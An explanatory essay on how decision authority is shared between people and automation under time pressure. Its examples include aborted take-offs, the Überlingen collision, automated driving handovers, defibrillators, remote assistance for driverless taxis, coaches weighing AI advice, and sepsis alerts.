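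If the warning comes too late for anyone to stop safely, continuing is right whether or not the engine has failed. Suppose the probability that it has failed is 0.7, and that flying away with a failed engine counts as a loss of 20 units and an overrun as a loss of 500. The average loss is 0.7 × 20 = 14 units with automation that always continues, and 0.95 × 14 + 0.05 × 500, or about 38, with a pilot who mistakenly stops 5% of the time.

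There is also a short interval in which the automation can still stop but the pilot can't. If a needless stop at that speed loses 40 units and a timely stop for a real failure loses nothing, stopping at every warning loses 12 units, slightly less than the 14 from continuing. But if only half the warnings are genuine, stopping loses 20 and continuing loses 10. Whether the automation should take over therefore depends on how reliable its sensor is.

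In a 2000 journal article, Inagaki again concluded that designers should let authority over the decision pass between the pilot and the automation according to circumstances, rather than always giving it to one of them.

This proof applies to the model, and real take-offs are more complicated. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, notes that a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms similar to those of engine failure. Sometimes the aircraft will not fly at all. Albright describes an Ameristar MD-83 with a jammed elevator, which the crew could not detect until they tried to lift the nose. They correctly abandoned the take-off at a speed where the usual rule is to continue. Automation that forced every late take-off to continue would have prevented them from stopping.

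Pilots' acceptance is another difficulty. Inagaki himself says that no pilot would accept automation that stopped the aircraft while she was trying to take off. This doesn't matter when it is too late to stop at all, since the automation only continues the takeoff. But in the interval just before that, the automation would have to stop the aircraft without the pilot.

### Should a person always have the final say?

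The opposing principle, human-centred automation, is that a person must always keep final authority over the machine. The aviation researcher Charles Billings and the human-factors researcher David Woods are its best-known advocates. It rules out level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless someone vetoes it in time, and every level above that.

There are good reasons for the principle. Computers fail, and they also act on bad data. If a computer can take control by itself, the crew has to watch for that as well as fly the aircraft. In 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya after its pilot and autopilot worked against each other. According to Inagaki, the pilot had accidentally told the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb away, then tried to land without properly cancelling the command. The autopilot treated his efforts as a disturbance and countered them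 with more force.

The engineer William Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, gives the main reply. He argues that a person has the least attention to spare for requesting help when she most needs it. If she had time to instruct and supervise the aid, she could probably do the task herself.

Inagaki and colleagues had 30 students run a simulated heating plant in which pipes leaked or burst. In one condition the computer could only warn and advise, and in the other it could also send a repair crew or shut down the plant by itself. Far more accidents happened when it could only advise. But the students helped avoid unnecessary shutdowns and managed small leaks more efficiently, especially when the warnings were reliable. A fixed rule about who has authority would have given up one benefit or the other.

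Some fighter aircraft have a system that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a crash into the ground, and flies the manoeuvre itself only if the pilot doesn't respond. This compromise keeps pilots in control as long as they respond, but can still help one who has blacked out.

### Telling the pilot what to do

Designers can also leave the pilot in charge but shorten her task. An "Engine Failure" warning means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so she has to check her speed before she knows what to do. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" instead, and found it more effective than the conventional warning.

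This fits the model, in which a "Go" message makes the pilot as good as the automation once it is too late to stop. While only the automation can still stop in time, the message can't help enough, because the pilot has to read it and move her hands. Inagaki later reported that decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than with authority passing back and forth.

An "Abort" message can also be right when it appears and wrong a second later. Inagaki and colleagues called this time-fragility and proposed a display that would make it visible. A pilot who has time only to obey the message isn't really checking it, so although she keeps formal authority, she will probably be wrong if the sensor is wrong.

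### The Überlingen collision

Even a clear instruction can leave a crew with too much to work out if it conflicts with one from another source. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, was crossing southern Germany at 36,000 feet, and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots was approaching at the same height. A single controller in Zurich was working two positions while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and part of his conflict-warning system. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to ring him, but couldn't get through.

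The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued coordinated orders for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the system's order was to climb, but another pilot answered that the controller was sending them down. The controller, who didn't know about the automated orders, repeated his own. Both aircraft descended and collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

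Either plan would probably have worked if both aircraft had followed it. The controller expected the Boeing to stay level, and the automated order to the Boeing depended on the Tupolev climbing. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, notes that these automated orders come 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and that pilots should respond within five seconds. The Tupolev's crew did not have time to find out why the two orders differed.

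German investigators named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending after the automated system had told them to climb. They also found that the rules for using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important protections against collision and the system as an additional aid.

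In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must follow the system's order even if it contradicts the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the system's order. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

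A clear order of priority works only if the controller learns in time that it applies. In *A Role of Ergonomics in Aviation Systems*, Kakimoto describes a near mid-air collision in which both aircraft had received automated orders that the controllers could not see on their radar. She discusses sending the orders directly to the controllers' displays, which would save the seconds a pilot needs to report them.

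### Drivers taking back control

A driver whose car has been steering itself has a harder job than a pilot watching the runway, because she may have to put down a phone, look up and find out where the other cars are before she starts driving.

Drivers asked to take over from an automated car respond quickly on average, but some take much longer. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, and more slowly when they had been using a handheld device. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency, and their times ranged from about 2 to nearly 26 seconds. Some of the longer times may have been due to sensible caution.

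These studies measure when a driver starts to act, but she may take longer to drive well. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse, for example checking their mirrors less. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over. These results all come from simulators, where nobody can get hurt, so the exact times may differ on real roads.

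UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, requires the system to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. If she doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, usually slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It generally has to wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start at once after a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve by itself.

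Ten seconds is much longer than the average response time, but shorter than the slowest response in Eriksson and Stanton's study and far shorter than the time Merat and colleagues' drivers needed to steer steadily. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. The figure is defensible because if the driver has not taken over by then, the car should slow down rather than continue uncontrolled.

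The arrangement depends on the car alerting the driver in time. The engineer Amy Pritchett complains in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* that most autonomous systems cannot detect their own limits and alert a human. In an experiment described in Inagaki's 2005 paper, twenty students drove with a simulated cruise control that could not brake hard enough if the car ahead slowed sharply. After seven trials in which the system correctly warned them to brake, it failed to warn them, and they responded significantly later. They had learned to wait for the warning, a short-term version of the inattention that can develop over months of driving.

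### Deciding the rule in advance

Before take-off, crews calculate V1, the speed above which it may be too late to stop on the runway. During the take-off, they mainly have to compare the aircraft's speed with that number. They have therefore done much of the understanding and deciding before the decision window opens, and use the window itself to detect a problem and act.

At many airlines, pilots stop for any warning up to a set speed, typically 80 or 100 knots. Between that speed and V1, they stop only for an engine failure or something that makes the aircraft unsafe to fly. Designers use the same idea to decide what pilots should hear. Inagaki gives the example of an airliner whose fire bell stays silent after V1 until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed. The delay keeps information from the crew when they could do little with it and might make a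 mistake by reacting.

*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, a 2026 paper on people working with AI agents, likewise recommends planning ahead and preparing routines. Hospitals already do this when they authorise trained nurses to shock a patient in cardiac arrest without waiting for a doctor.

A rule made in advance works only if someone can quickly recognise that it applies and the assumptions behind it are correct. If the runway is more slippery than the crew allowed for, V1, the speed above which they should not abort takeoff, will be too high, however carefully they obey it. In competition, a fixed rule also makes a team predictable.

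### Letting the machine act alone

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the patient loses consciousness within seconds. She can't approve a shock, and a doctor is unlikely to be with her. An implanted defibrillator therefore detects the rhythm and delivers the shock by itself, usually within about 10 to 20 seconds.

The device can also be wrong, such as by mistaking a fast but less dangerous rhythm for a lethal one. Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012), in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three device settings. The conventional setting began treatment after 2.5 seconds at 170 heartbeats a minute. The second did not treat rates below 200, and the third waited longer before treating, including 60 seconds at rates between 170 and 199.

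Over an average of 1.4 years, about 20% of patients with conventional settings received inappropriate treatment, compared with 4% to 5% in the other two groups. The death rate was 6.6% with conventional settings, 3.2% with the higher threshold and 4.9% with the longer delay, though the difference between the longer delay and conventional settings could have been due to chance. Many fast rhythms stop by themselves, so the devices had been acting sooner than they needed to. A machine may therefore be able to wait before acting even when a person has no time to intervene.

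Automatic braking raises the same problem for drivers. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare a car that warns an inattentive driver with one that brakes for her. If the computer recognises 95% of dangerous situations and correctly detects 99% of the time that she isn't braking, automatic braking prevents 94% of the accidents (0.95 × 0.99). If drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings, a warning prevents 66% (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.70).

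In safe situations, a system that warns the driver and one that brakes automatically are equally likely to react by mistake. A false warning is only annoying, but false braking can cause a rear-end collision. Waiting longer lets the computer gather more evidence and make fewer mistakes, but it also leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning, which strengthens the case for automatic braking.

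Whether people accept such systems depends partly on what the machine takes over. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted a car that braked when they had failed to. They were less happy with one that stopped them from changing lanes, even though it prevented accidents. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray had warned in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (1999) that improved safety alone might not persuade people to accept a machine taking authority.

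Emergency autoland takes full control of a flight. In Garmin's version, a passenger can press a button to start it if the pilot collapses, or it can activate itself. It chooses an airport, tells air traffic control, lands and stops the engines. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver.

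The system's synthetic voice announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator, both pilots were conscious and had put on oxygen masks. They could have switched the system off, but let it continue because they were unsure what else might go wrong. The Royal Australian Air Force treats the case as an example of trusted automation giving people more room to decide when seconds matter. That seems right, though it is a single landing with two working pilots as a backup. A flight with no pilot able to intervene would be a harder test.

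### Stopping first and asking afterwards

A driverless taxi that meets confusing roadworks can stop and request help from a person. Waymo, the largest American operator, says that its remote assistants answer questions and suggest routes while the car continues to drive itself. Since the car is stationary or moving slowly, the assistant may have many seconds to look at the camera images.

In February 2026, Waymo told the US senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants, some of them in the Philippines, were on duty at any one time for some 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. Waymo said the typical one-way connection delay was about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car doing 30 mph travels about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, before the assistant can begin to react. That delay is acceptable for advising a stationary car, but not for emergency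 braking.

Markey reported the following month that none of the companies he had asked would disclose how often their cars needed help. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether 43 cars per assistant is too many. Even the average might not settle the question, because many cars could ask for help at once. If each of 3,000 cars asks one 30-second question an hour, 25 assistants are busy on average, and 70 are more than enough. But if 600 cars ask in the same minute, the last one waits more than four minutes.

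On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a human assistant to confirm this. The company said that a surge in these requests caused delays. Cars stood still at junctions, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service. Waiting for help was a safe fallback for each car, but it blocked traffic when many cars did it at once.

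A person who has time to answer can still answer wrongly. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and prompted an assistant to say whether the bus's warning signals were on. According to US accident investigators, the assistant wrongly said no, and the car drove past while the signals were flashing.

The fallback can also cause harm. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Staying still would have been safer, but the software had not detected that she was underneath.

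### Who is responsible for a rule fixed in advance

The people who write a rule have weeks to consider a choice that the person following it must make in seconds. They can consult accident records and test alternatives, so they should bear most of the responsibility for its content. Those who follow the rule are still responsible for knowing it and recognising when it applies, provided their employer has trained them well enough to do so.

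For an implanted defibrillator, the manufacturer decides which settings are possible and the doctor chooses among them, ideally after discussing the choice with the patient. An unnecessary shock from a reasonable setting doesn't necessarily mean anyone was at fault. But whoever has authority over a rule also has to change it when the evidence changes, so a doctor who kept the old settings for an ordinary patient without considering the 2012 trial would be harder to defend.

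Responsibility for exceptions is harder to assign. ICAO lets a pilot disregard a collision-avoidance order that would endanger her aircraft, and she may be the only person able to tell that it would. But every exception gives her more to work out before she acts. It seems fair to hold her responsible for exceptions she had the training and time to recognise, such as an aircraft that will not lift off. If she follows the rule in a case that nobody foresaw, the people who wrote and approved it are more accountable than she is.

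After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide. The company had tolerated having only one controller on duty at night. Inagaki and Sheridan argue more generally that it may be unwise to blame someone who had full authority but almost no time. The Tupolev's crew had formal authority over their aircraft throughout, but only 36 seconds to choose between two orders. Other people could have decided years earlier which order should take priority.

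## What the person knows that the system does not

The best reason to involve a person in a live decision is that she may have information the system lacks, such as that a player has started to limp. If she has the same facts as the system and weighs them less consistently, most of her changes will be mistakes, even when she has time to act.

### Updating a belief

In a partly observable setting, the fact that matters most is often hidden. A coach can't see inside a player's hamstring, so he has to work with a belief, here the probability that the player is injured, and revise it as signals arrive. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision:

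odds of injury after the signal = odds before × P(signal | injured) / P(signal | fit)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times as often the signal appears in injured players as in fit ones. A signal with a ratio of 10 is strong evidence of injury. If fit players show the signal just as often as injured ones, the ratio is 1 and the signal is not evidence of injury, however dramatic it looks.

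The hidden fact can also change between readings. If a fit player has a chance h of getting injured in any minute, the probability p that he is injured rises to p + (1 − p)h over the next minute, even if nobody sees anything new. A reading therefore becomes less informative as it ages, whether it comes from a player's last sprint or a blood test taken six hours ago.

### A limp that the sensors miss

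In an invented example, software uses tracking data to estimate that a footballer has a 10% chance of being injured. If he is fit, keeping him on gives the team a 2-point better chance of winning than bringing on a substitute. If he is injured, keeping him on makes its chance 6 points worse. The coach should therefore keep him on when

2(1 − p) > 6p

which is true when p is below 25%. At 10%, keeping him on gains 1.2 points on average, so the software recommends it. (Counting the harm to the player's health would lower the threshold.)

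The coach then notices a limp, which the sensors don't pick up. Suppose 60% of injured players limp like this, but only 6% of fit ones do, perhaps because of a knock that will wear off. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds of injury rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. Keeping him on now loses 2.2 points on average, so the coach should take him off. The software's recommendation was sensible given its data, which didn't include the limp.

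Suppose instead that the player had gone down clutching his leg and grimacing. This is more vivid than a limp, but players also do it to win free kicks or waste time. If 60% of injured players and 40% of fit ones do it, the ratio is only 1.5 and the probability of injury rises to about 14%, so the player should stay on. A coach who reacts as strongly as he would to a limp would take the player off and lower the team's chance of winning by almost a percentage point.

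A coach can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the software put a player's chance of injury at 3% before the match and raised it to 10% because his sprints had slowed. The coach sees that the player looks slow and treats this as new evidence of injury. If it gets the same weight again, the coach's estimate rises to about 29%, leading to a needless substitution.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines private information with AI advice. If she updates her beliefs perfectly, the advice never makes her decisions worse on average, but it can make them worse if she ignores the overlap between what she knows and what the AI knows.

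In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors, radiologists seem to have made both kinds of mistake (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). They gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and they did not allow for the overlap between the two. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone.

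Agarwal and Moehring (2025) later studied why people respond too little to confident AI predictions, and found that the main reason was overconfidence in their own information rather than doubt about the AI. In their fact-checking study, the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's predictions. The coach who reacts too strongly to a grimace has the same problem, because he mainly overestimates how much he has learned from watching.

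### Testing for private information

Many people who override a system believe they know something useful that the system does not. An organisation can test this by checking whether their choices still predict the outcome among cases where the system had the same inputs. If their choices add no information about the outcome, then Y and Ŷ are independent given X, where X is the system's inputs, Ŷ is the person's choice and Y is the outcome.

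*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient and could use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk with nine inputs, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin.

The researchers took 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs and swapped the admission decisions within some of the pairs. Most swaps would not have changed the number of errors, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. A swap would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. If the doctors had known nothing useful beyond the nine inputs, those 44 pairs should have split about evenly. The probability of a split this uneven by chance was below one in 1,000.

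The doctors were nevertheless less accurate than a simple rule. They made the right decision for 55% of patients, while admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60%. Much of the difference comes from the doctors' caution. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it. They admitted 99% of those who did, compared with 98% under the rule. A hospital looking only at accuracy might have automated the decision and lost whatever the doctors knew.

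The test can't show what the doctors knew, or whether it could be added to the software's inputs. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous but aren't among the nine inputs. If the doctors were asking patients about their medication, the hospital could add that question to the form and enter the answer into the software. A doctor's impression that a patient looks ill would be harder to add.

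The person's decision can also change the outcome that the test is meant to predict. A coach may take off a player with a slight strain and so prevent a serious injury. If the records then show no injury, the coach appears to have made a mistake. Alur and colleagues partly avoided this problem because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment.

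A follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), sorted the patients into seven groups. Within each group, simple statistical models could not tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but the doctors' decisions still carried some information. Using those decisions in every group reduced the predictions' average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could have been due to chance.

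The doctors' judgement seemed to be most useful for one group of patients. A policy that consulted them only for that group would have automated 86% of decisions. It would have caught 97.4% of the patients who needed admission and needlessly admitted 53.6% of the others, compared with 77.0% under the doctors. International guidelines recommend catching at least 99% of serious cases, so a hospital probably could not use this policy. But the result suggests that people may have valuable knowledge about a minority of cases and very little to add about the rest. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) likewise found that people could improve on algorithms in some cases, and that these cases can be identified in advance. Learning to defer relies on both.

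### Combining private information with advice

A person who knows something the algorithm doesn't may not use that knowledge well. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong suspected that people use "naïve advice weighting", mixing their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions whether or not they have private information about the case.

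Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas. The shopkeeper knows about a local festival that should add 40, so she predicts 140. If she always averages the two predictions, she orders 120, which relies too much on the algorithm and leaves out half of the festival's expected sales. The following week the algorithm predicts 100 again, and she guesses 120 without any special knowledge. She orders 110, which relies too little on the algorithm, because she had no reason to depart from its prediction.

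In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They did show this habit, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which information the algorithm used, but not how it worked, reduced the error by 25%. In a third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information reduced the error by 34%.

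These results suggest that it may be better to ask a coach or clinician what she has noticed that the software could have missed, and how much that should change its estimate. Asking "What would you do?" invites her to work through the whole case again, including the parts the software has already analysed. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports asking for an adjustment with mathematical models. Because people make random errors, predictions in these models are more accurate when people report only an adjustment for their private information than when they give a complete forecast.

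But participants in the demand experiments were not watching a match. A coach with ten seconds to decide may not be able to separate the limp from his general feeling that the player is having a bad day. He would probably need to practise answering the question beforehand.

### AI in match tactics

In September 2025 the Oakland Ballers, a minor professional baseball team, let an AI system manage most of a home game. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that their manager, Aaron Miles, would get instructions about the line-up, pinch hitters and pitching changes from a tablet in the dugout. The starting pitcher was already set. Ministry of Sport's *Oakland Ballers to Make History with AI-Managed Baseball Game* adds that people kept control of base-running, which depends on what is happening from second to second.

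Miles could override the system, and did so once. According to CCStartup, he replaced the starting catcher, who was ill. He had anticipated this kind of override. MarketBeat's *Oakland Ballers to use artificial intelligence to manage Saturday home game* reports that, before the game, he said human judgement might still be necessary for injuries and players' condition. He didn't object to the system's tactics, but it had no information about the catcher's illness.

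The Ballers won 3–2, according to The Fourth Quarter's *How Can You Not Be Romantic About AI Coaching*. The win is very weak evidence that AI can manage a baseball team. The software company Distillery had trained the system to approximate Miles's decisions, and it reportedly made the same choices about pitchers, pinch hitters and the line-up he would have made. If so, the team would have played much the same game under Miles. The Ballers were also a strong team, with about 70 wins.

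We would learn almost nothing from one game, even if an AI manager made different choices. Suppose better tactics raised a team's chance of winning from 60% to 62%, which would be a large effect for a manager. Researchers would need more than 9,000 games under each manager to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They would learn faster by comparing individual decisions, as they can with challenges to ball and strike calls.

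HamKam, a Norwegian football club, had a worse result when it put its second team under an AI coach. The team started in an ordinary 4-5-1 formation and took the lead. The system then switched the team to a 1-0-9 and had the goalkeeper take throw-ins (SoccerBible, 2025), and HamKam lost 6–1. VCoaching describes the match as a friendly that was run with an IT sponsor and produced a funny video.

Neither account names anyone who could reject the instructions. Any experienced coach with that authority and a wish to win would surely have refused to play 1-0-9, so either nobody had the authority or nobody who had it wanted to spoil the experiment. The match shows that one system gave terrible advice, but it is little evidence of how well a coach working with such a system would do.

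During the off-season, well before the decision window opened, Seattle Reign head coach Laura Harvey asked ChatGPT which formation would beat each team in the US women's league. For two of them it suggested a back five (five defenders), and she told a podcast that this was why she tried it, according to CBS Sports' *NWSL coach Laura Harvey says she asked AI about soccer tactics*. Particle.news' *Seattle Reign's Laura Harvey Says She Used ChatGPT to Test Back-Five Tactics* reports that her staff studied the idea in depth before adapting it.

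The suggestion had no effect until Harvey adopted it, so she didn't need to override anything. She and her staff could also combine it with what they knew about their players. Seattle went from 13th in 2024 to the playoffs in 2025, but much else changed between the two seasons. Harvey did not name the two opponents. According to Particle.news, analysts' best guesses were a match that Seattle lost 1–0 and another that it won 1–0.

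### Fourth downs

American football offers a much larger sample of decisions. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball 10 yards. On fourth down, the coach decides whether the team will kick the ball away, try a field goal for three points, or "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards. If the team goes for it and fails, the opponent takes over where the play ended.

The economist David Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used data from three National Football League seasons to estimate whether teams had a better chance of winning if they kicked on fourth down or "went for it" by trying to gain the yards they still needed. Coaches rarely went for it, so he used third-down plays to estimate how often fourth-down attempts would succeed. In the first quarter of games, the model favoured going for it on 1,068 fourth downs, but teams kicked on 959 of them. It favoured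 kicking on another 1,604, and teams went for it on nine of those.

Coaches know things that the model leaves out, such as a lineman's sore ankle or how tired the other team looks. But if this knowledge explained most of their departures from the model, some of it should have favored going for it. Coaches should then have gone for it against the model's advice fairly often, and they almost never did. Romer's figures suggest that coaches were being cautious instead, unless the model was biased, as it would be, for example, if gaining two yards was harder on fourth down than on third.

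In *What Was Lost?* (2019), Derrick Yam and Michael Lopez instead compared fourth downs on which coaches went for it with similar ones on which they kicked. They estimated that better decisions would be worth about 0.4 wins a season to the average team. This method avoids relying on third-down plays, but researchers can only match plays on recorded facts. Coaches may go for it when they can see that the defence is exhausted, in which case the attempts they skipped would have gone less well than the ones they tried.

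NFL coaches have since gone for it on fourth down more often, rather than kicking. The rate rose from roughly one in eight in the mid-2010s to about one in five by the early 2020s. Coaches presumably know as much about their players' injuries as before, which means a large part of the earlier kicking can't have been due to private information. Offences have also improved, which would justify some of the change.

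*Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz et al., 2023) uses data from 2014 to 2022 to infer coaches' attitudes to risk from their choices. Coaches acted as if they gave extra weight to bad outcomes, especially in their team's half of the field, where failure gives the opponent the ball near the team's goal line. They became less cautious over the period.

It is hard to separate caution from fear of blame, because both lead to kicking. A coach who cares only about winning has no reason to prefer a safer choice that makes winning less likely, so a coach who prefers one may be overestimating the danger or protecting his job. In 2009 Bill Belichick, coaching the New England Patriots, went for it on fourth down from deep in his own half while leading Indianapolis by six points with about two minutes left. The attempt failed and the Patriots lost by a point. Commentators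 criticised him heavily, though several statistical analyses supported the decision. Coaches who kick and lose rarely face such criticism, although this may change as it becomes normal to blame people for rejecting a model's advice. A better test of fear of blame would be to check whether the same coach kicks more often in similar situations when his job is at risk.

The model's advice is also less certain than it looks. Ryan Brill, Ronald Yurko and Abraham Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, Have Some Humility*, found far more uncertainty about the best fourth-down decision than analysts usually admit in public. When the model puts one option ahead by half a percentage point, even weak private information can justify choosing the other, but the coach needs to know something important to justify that choice when the gap is five points.

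### What an opponent adds

Opponents in sport try to mislead each other. A football defence can hide its plan until the play starts, and a club may keep an injury secret so that opponents can't target the player. A coach may know about his own team's injuries but has to guess at the other team's.

An opponent can also produce false signals. Suppose a defence moves players forward before 80% of the plays on which it attacks the quarterback and before 20% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the movement is useful evidence. If the defence then makes the same movement before 80% of its other plays too, the ratio falls to 1. A system trained on last season's games would keep treating the movement as a warning until someone noticed. A coach might notice sooner, particularly one who has used the same trick.

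An opponent can exploit a predictable policy. In this invented example, a team needs two yards on fourth down, and the table shows its chance of success.

| | Defence prepares for a run | Defence prepares for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Team runs | 40% | 70% |
| Team passes | 60% | 50% |

In past games, the defence prepared for a run 40% of the time, so running succeeded 58% of the time and passing 54%. A model based on those games therefore recommends running. That is correct for the next play, but if the team always runs, the defence will learn to prepare for it and the success rate will fall to 40%. Always passing would do better, but its success rate would still fall to 50% once the defence adjusted.

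The team can guarantee itself 55% by randomly choosing to run a quarter of the time and pass the rest, even if the defence knows these proportions. But it gives up the 58% it could have had against a defence that never adjusts. Randomising is therefore most valuable against opponents who study the team and meet it often.

People are not very good at being random. Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, analysed more than three million baseball pitches and about 125,000 football plays. In both sports, teams switched between options too often. For example, a fastball was less likely after another fastball. Opponents can exploit this habit. A coach who wants to call a running play a quarter of the time would do better drawing a random number than trusting instinct.

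Human unpredictability is more useful when it comes from private information. If a coach calls a running play because he has seen a defender limping, the choice may surprise the opponent as much as a random one would, and it is more likely to work. Human judgement may also be the only option in a new situation, where nobody can estimate the figures in the table. But a coach who ignores the model merely to be unpredictable is likely to do worse than a random strategy would. If one option is better whatever the opponent does, he should choose it.

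A football team can't easily hide whether it will go for it on fourth down, because the opponent can usually see whether the kicker comes onto the field. Randomness is therefore more useful in choosing the play than in deciding whether to kick.

### Sepsis warning systems

In sepsis care, the software lacks facts mainly because nobody has measured or recorded them. A clinician at the bedside can see that a patient's skin has become mottled or that he is struggling to breathe, and his daughter may mention that he is unusually confused. The software may have only a normal temperature reading from four hours ago.

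However, the clinician's information often overlaps with the software's. A nurse who is worried about a patient may order extra tests or check his blood pressure more often, and alerts from software that uses this activity partly reflect her worry. If she treats such an alert as independent confirmation, she counts the same evidence twice, as the coach did with the slow sprints.

Early systems often left clinicians with a lot to correct. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, an independent evaluation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about seven of every eight alerts were false, so clinicians had to dismiss most of the alerts and find most of the patients with sepsis themselves.

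The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, asks clinicians to confirm or dismiss its sepsis alerts. *Factors Driving Provider Adoption of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Katharine Henry and colleagues, 2022) reported that clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Among patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic ordered about 1.85 hours sooner than the others.

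A related study of TREWS, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters, found that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. This was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies death rates of roughly 14.3% with a fast response and 17.6% without. But the study did not assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates it at serious risk of bias because clinicians may respond faster when patients are obviously ill or when more staff are on shift.

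These biases could work in opposite directions. Better-staffed shifts probably save lives in other ways too, which would make prompt confirmation look more effective than it is. Patients who look very ill are more likely to die, which would make it look less effective. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences in severity, but they could not adjust for what a clinician saw and did not record. That information makes her judgement valuable, but its absence from the records makes the effect of her response hard to measure.

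Randomised trials are more convincing. The SCREEN trial, published in December 2024, introduced sepsis alerts at randomly assigned times on 45 Saudi hospital wards with about 60,000 adult patients. An alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor when the patient had at least two of three warning signs, which were fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state, according to NEJM Journal Watch. A person usually has to notice the last of these. Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were on, and those with an alert were more likely to get lactate tests and intravenous fluids, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024).

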